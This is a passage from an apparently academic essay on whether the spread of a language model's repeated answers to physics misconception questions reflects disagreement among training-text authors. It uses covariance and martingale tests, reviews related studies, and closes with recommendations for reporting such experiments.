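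The third design can support either of two comparisons, and the class matrix helps to choose between them. If each transcript is consistent but the transcripts disagree with one another, the off-diagonal entry is near zero, as in a class divided between Newton's law and the misconception. If every transcript contains the same mixture of right and wrong answers, the largest eigenvalue is close to 1, and the language model looks more like one inconsistent student taking the test repeatedly. *Stable Personas* (2026) offers a possible parallel to this second case. When language models described their assigned personas, stable differences between conversations accounted for only 5.5 percent of the variance.

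The early ChatGPT trials by Wheeler and colleagues came close to the third design, since most of them put the whole Force Concept Inventory in one conversation. Sorting the answers in each conversation by idea would show whether ChatGPT used the same idea on all five force and motion questions, and whether that idea changed from one conversation to the next.

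## What variation between repeated answers measures

Suppose someone asks a language model the lift question 100 times, each time in a new context, and 59 of the answers are Newtonian. This could happen because about 59 percent of the authors it imitates hold Newtonian beliefs, as the mixture explanation suggests, or because it imitates one undecided author who would give a Newtonian answer about 59 percent of the time.

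### Variance between authors and within them

Score a Newtonian answer as 1 and an answer that follows the misconception as 0. With the invented authors from earlier, the average score is 0.59 and the variance is 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242. The law of total variance splits this figure into two parts:

Var(X) = Var(E[X | a]) + E[Var(X | a)]

Here X is the score, a is the author, and E means an average. The first term measures how far apart the authors' averages are. Newtonian authors average 0.95 and the others 0.05, so this term is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.05)² = 0.194. The second term measures how much one author's answers vary, which is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048 for either group. Disagreement between authors therefore accounts for about 80 percent of the variance, and their slips for the rest.

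If one undecided source replaced all these authors and gave the Newtonian answer to every question with probability 0.59, independently each time, the total variance would still be 0.242, but all of it would be within the source. As with the two imaginary physics classes, we can't distinguish the two cases by repeating one question in separate contexts.

For example, GPT-5.2 was right about the falling pendulum in 60 percent of runs, but those runs alone cannot show how much of the variance, if any, comes from disagreement among the people who wrote the training text.

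Asking two equivalent questions in one context does separate the two cases. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both answers are Newtonian, minus the product of the separate probabilities. For the mixture, that is

0.6 × 0.95² + 0.4 × 0.05² − 0.59² = 0.194

which is exactly the variance between authors. For the undecided source, it is 0.59² − 0.59² = 0. The difference is large enough to detect with few runs. In 30 contexts, the undecided source would usually produce an estimate within 0.09 of zero.

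*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same point about image classifiers. A network may give two labels equal probability because a drawing is ambiguous or because the network has seen too little data. Its prediction for one label is the same in both cases, but its joint prediction for two labels of the same drawing can differ.

A language model can learn this distinction. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) trained a small model on questions with a fixed answer and questions that got a new random answer each time they appeared. For an example question of each kind, the model at first gave the two possible answers about equal probability. When the context included an answer, the model adopted it for questions with a fixed answer, even if it was wrong, and ignored it for the others.

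The covariance equals the variance between authors only if each author is as likely to give the Newtonian answer to one question as to the other. The Maryland students did not meet this condition, since 90 percent were right about the sphere and 54 percent about the lift. Between 44 and 54 percent of them therefore got both right, which puts the covariance between −0.046 and 0.054. A language model that imitated these students perfectly would be hard to tell from an undecided source on this pair of questions, so the test needs questions that people tend to get right or wrong together.

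### Staying with the first answer

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a language model picks an author at the start of each context and then answers as that author. Researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. The transcript up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and had made no choice specific to that run. When the researchers sampled an option and wrote it into the text, the model's later preference matched it about 99 percent of the time.

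The same would be true of an imagined author. Before the first answer about the lift, contexts that will turn out Newtonian are no different from those that will not. The first sampled answer creates the difference, and the covariance measures how strongly later answers follow that first answer. However, a model that simply tends to match its earlier answers would also produce a positive covariance.

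Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how seeing its first answer affects whether a language model changes it. They asked Gemma 3 12B questions such as whether a town's latitude is 16.8 or 25.3, then let it reconsider with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". They also varied whether another language model supposedly agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion. Averaged over these three conditions, Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when it could not see the first answer and 13.1 percent when it could. With the answer visible and no outside opinion, it never changed its answer.

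An ideal predictor would also change its answer less often in this test, because an author who has just given one latitude will rarely give another. The result therefore fits both explanations. The copying that Sandhan and colleagues found in questionnaires is a cruder form of the problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports it even between similarly worded items that measure different things.

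One control is to choose questions for which repeating an answer and repeating an idea give different results. For example, a researcher can ask about a lift going up at constant speed and then about one going down. Under the misconception, the cable pulls harder than gravity on the way up and less hard on the way down. If "harder" scores 1, "equal" scores 0 and "less hard" scores −1, and slips are ignored, the covariance between the two scores is −0.24 for the 0.6 and 0.4 mixture. It is +0.24 for a language model that starts with the same probabilities but repeats the wording of its first answer.

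Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied this logic to personality tests in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", whereas someone who habitually picks high numbers agrees with both. For the five traits they tested, such habits explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation between 56 language models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. The models saw each item in a separate context, so their habits did not come from copying earlier answers.

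Reversing the direction of the lift detects a model that copies words, but not one that recognises the idea behind its first answer and sticks to it. Changing who supposedly gave the first answer doesn't settle whether a model is doing this either. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that a planted moral judgement influenced language models far more when the prompt presented it as their own earlier view, though the effect was much weaker in newer models. The difference could arise because models stick to their earlier answers, or because they infer what the Assistant believes, which a user's opinion reveals little about.

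A better control would use two beliefs that often occur together in people but do not imply each other. For example, people who think that the cable pulls harder may also tend to think that heavy objects fall faster. A language model that only stays consistent with its first answer should not change its prediction about falling objects, but a model that infers an author from that answer should, by an amount that researchers could compare with data from students.

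### What longer sequences reveal

Asking more than two questions in one context also helps. The table shows the covariance between pairs of answers for four imaginary sources. Each source gives the Newtonian answer 59 percent of the time at every position in the sequence.

| Source | First and second answers | First and fifth | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of authors | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
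| One undecided source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies its previous answer 80% of the time, otherwise answers afresh | 0.194 | 0.099 | 0.194 |
| Copies its first answer 80% of the time, otherwise answers afresh | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.155 |

With two answers, both copying sources look just like the mixture. With five, neither does.

For the mixture, every pair has the same covariance because its answers are exchangeable, which means that putting a sequence in a different order does not change its probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property:

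p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ)

Here Z₁ to Zₙ are the answers so far, and k is any positive whole number. The prediction for the next answer must equal the prediction for any later answer, after averaging over everything that might come in between. In the example, the probability of a Newtonian answer starts at 0.59. After one answer it rises to 0.92 or falls to 0.12, but the average is 0.59 × 0.92 + 0.41 × 0.12, which is still 0.59. If the average moved, the model's own answers would be shifting its predictions on average without adding new information. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

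When the property holds, long sequences of answers can distinguish the mixture from the undecided source, even though single answers cannot. Suppose each context contains 20 equivalent questions. The mixture gives about 19 Newtonian answers in 60 percent of contexts and about 1 in the rest, so the results show both the authors' weights and how often they slip. The undecided source gives about 12 in every context. Falck and colleagues make the general point that sampled sequences can identify this distribution of underlying rates, but samples of the next answer alone cannot.

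However, passing the test does not prove that a source is a mixture. The undecided source passes because its prediction never changes. The source that copies its first answer also passes, because that answer affects all later ones equally. Only the source that copies its previous answer fails.

### Tests of the martingale property

Falck and colleagues tested language models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on simple data with a known source. In one experiment, they showed the models 50 results from a biased or fair coin and had them generate more. Sequences of 25 new results mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, although GPT-4's fell outside it for two of the three coins. Sequences of 100 fell outside it more often. The researchers found further deviations when the data were decimal numbers or invented patients with symptoms and diseases.

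The researchers note one reason to be lenient about long sequences. If a model has a 1 percent chance of losing track of the task at each step, it has a 22 percent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 percent chance within 100, so they concentrated on short sequences. The models are also old, and the coin task doesn't involve misconceptions.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question repeatedly in one context, and recorded the exact probability of each option. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. *Position* (2025), a paper about networks trained for statistical prediction, describes a similar early violation followed by stability.

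The settled probabilities were not necessarily better. On a test of common sense, Llama was right 78 percent of the time when asked normally, but its sequences of answers implied an accuracy of only 50 percent. When Kim and colleagues began each sequence with five answers from separate contexts, accuracy returned to 78 percent. The instructions had included a sample output with a mix of letters. Kim and colleagues think the models used it only as a guide to format, but it may have encouraged Llama to vary its answers.

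This is a problem for the two-question test, because it relies on the first two answers, when drift is greatest. Researchers can check for the problem by randomising the question order. If a question gets the same share of Newtonian answers whether it comes first or second, drift is probably not distorting the covariance.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian but argue that the size of the error matters more. They gave Qwen2.5 models 256 random symbols and compared their predictions for the next symbol with the ideal. The models' predictions were worse than the ideal by only 0.011 to 0.039 bits, compared with the 1 bit of uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

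Whether that is small enough depends on the purpose. The smaller Qwen model's predictions for two-symbol sequences were off by at least 4 percentage points on average. After 256 observations, an ideal predictor's uncertainty about the underlying rate is at most about 3 points, so the model's error is too large to measure that uncertainty. But the invented authors differ by 90 points, from 0.05 to 0.95, so a language model could be far from exactly Bayesian and still reveal their disagreement.

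### Whether repeated runs are like participants

All this assumes that the answers vary, but Llama 3.3's ratings of people's ability did not vary when Brousse and Radpour used 30 sentences with "only". They ran each sentence 20 times with each of four layouts of the rating scale, and all 2,400 answers were the top rating. The probability of any other rating was therefore almost certainly below about 0.2 percent on average.

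Brousse and Radpour do not treat runs as participants because, they argue, variation between runs is noise around a single fixed judgement, while variation between people reflects real differences in interpretation. Their data do not establish the claim about runs. Each prompt had its own context, and separate contexts cannot show whether variation comes from noise around one judgement or from several judgements. For the "only" sentences, the answers did not vary between runs.

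The experiment shows that a temperature of 1 does not guarantee answers as varied as people's, and that identical answers across runs are not evidence that people agree. It is weaker evidence about physics answers, because a rating of somebody's baking has no correct answer, and people can differ by a point on the scale without holding rival theories. Physics answers also vary in at least some assistants, as GPT-5.2's did about the pendulum.

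How much repeated answers vary depends heavily on the model. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning, including physical reasoning. At a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2's repeated answers varied 72 percent as much as people's answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38 percent, Gemma 4's 14 percent and Claude Opus's 10 percent. These models presumably learned from much of the same public text. The amount of human disagreement in their training text is unlikely to differ sevenfold between companies, so most of this difference probably comes from how the companies trained their models.

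Variation can still follow real disagreement to some extent. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated survey respondents' answers always varied less than real ones. But on Singaporeans' views of homosexuality, the simulated answers kept 66 to 70 percent of the real variance, more than on other questions in the same comparison. The study suggests that the models recognised this as an ongoing moral dispute in Singapore.

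A model's repeated answers can also split for reasons unrelated to belief. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues collected, pirates walk past a treasure map without picking it up, and people conclude that the pirates already know where the treasure is. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the pirates' knowledge at 80 to 85 out of 100 in some runs and 20 to 30 in others. Wu and colleagues contrast the low ratings with runs in which Gemini interpreted the picture correctly, so the split may come from different interpretations of the picture rather than different beliefs about how pirates behave.

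Asking a model directly how people's answers vary is more accurate than sampling its own answers repeatedly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the distribution of human answers, its typical error on text experiments was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Sampling it ten times gave an error of 0.29. Wu and colleagues stress that the estimate is a prediction about people, whereas repeated sampling measures the model's own variability.

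### When agreement between runs is a sign of correctness

Sample frequencies might help show which answers to trust, even if they reveal little about authors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times by searching and reading short documents. Mehta called a question consistent for a model if the model's ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. The models were right 82 to 87 percent of the time on consistent questions and 41 to 65 percent on inconsistent ones.

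Part of this gap arises because models tend to answer easy questions both consistently and correctly. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship between consistency and correctness weakened but remained significant for three of the four models. It disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was consistent and correct on about two thirds of the questions.

Depending on the model, 5.5 to 10 percent of questions received consistent but wrong answers. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, because the runs often shared the same mistake. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised the accuracy of three models from 74–82 percent to 87–88 percent, but they then answered only 54–62 percent of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about 1 percentage point.

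Consistent answers were least reliable on the hardest questions. Of 61 cases in which a model answered a hard question consistently, the grading program marked 52 as wrong. About 30 percent of those were grading errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the key had "Pasek & Paul". That leaves roughly 36 real errors, about 60 percent of the 61 cases. This somewhat overstates the risk, because Mehta defined hard questions as those that the same models answered correctly less than 40 percent of the time. But nobody knows in advance which questions will be hard.

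The mixture explanation predicts both parts of this result. Runs agree when the model is much more likely to give one answer than any other. That answer is usually right, but it can also be a popular misconception or come from misreading a picture, as with GPT-5.2's answers about the drone and the boat.

Comparing different language models catches some of these errors. According to *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), when one model's samples agree with each other, other models tend to disagree with it more if its answer is wrong. The comparison fails when the models share the mistake. In another experiment from Wu and colleagues' collection, 97 percent of people worked out that a cloth was covering a bicycle by considering how cloth settles on an object. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus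 4.7 did so in nine. Wu and colleagues picked this case because it was extreme, so it does not show how common such errors are.

### Reading sample frequencies as a poll

Sample frequencies could serve as a poll of authors only under fairly strict conditions.

| Condition | What the frequencies reflect otherwise |
|---|---|
| A base model, or evidence that post-training left the weights alone | The Assistant's tendencies |
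| A temperature of 1, with no unlikely tokens excluded | An exaggerated lead for the most probable answers |
| Probabilities that match how often authors give each answer | The network's own errors |
| Wording that gives no hint about who is writing | The views of people who write in that style |
| The same reading of the question and picture in every run | Differences in reading as well as in belief |

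Even then, the poll would count text and not people, and answers and not beliefs. A share of 59 percent could come from 60 percent Newtonian authors who slip 5 percent of the time, or from 65 percent who slip 20 percent of the time. The covariance C between two equivalent questions in one context can separate these cases. If there are two groups with the same rate of slips s, and p is the share of Newtonian answers, then

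(1 − 2s)² = 4(C + (p − ½)²)

If p = 0.59 and C = 0.194, then s = 0.05 and the Newtonian weight is 0.6. With the same p and C = 0.082, s is 0.20 and the weight is 0.65. These estimates are reliable only if the model's tendency to repeat its first answer did not inflate C.

Researchers who publish such frequencies should therefore state whether each answer had its own context, and release whole transcripts so that others can calculate covariances. They should report how many times the model chose each option, because the share of right answers doesn't show whether the errors agree. They should also report the exact model version, the wording and order of the questions and options, the temperature, and the amount of reasoning allowed.

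The choice of model, settings and prompt can change a study's conclusion. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeated a well-known study of simulated survey respondents with different models, temperatures or reasoning settings, prompt formats and demographic details. The correlation between the pattern of associations in the simulated answers and the pattern in real people's answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

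Reporting only the temperature can make a model seem more consistent than it is. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated the same actions in over 99 percent of Mehta's runs. The service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta also changed top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, Gemini averaged 3.2 different sequences of actions per question.

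Finally, the number of runs limits the precision of all these figures. With 30 runs, a 59 percent share of correct answers has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the true probability of a correct answer could easily be below one half. In that case, the model would give the misconception every time at a temperature near zero.
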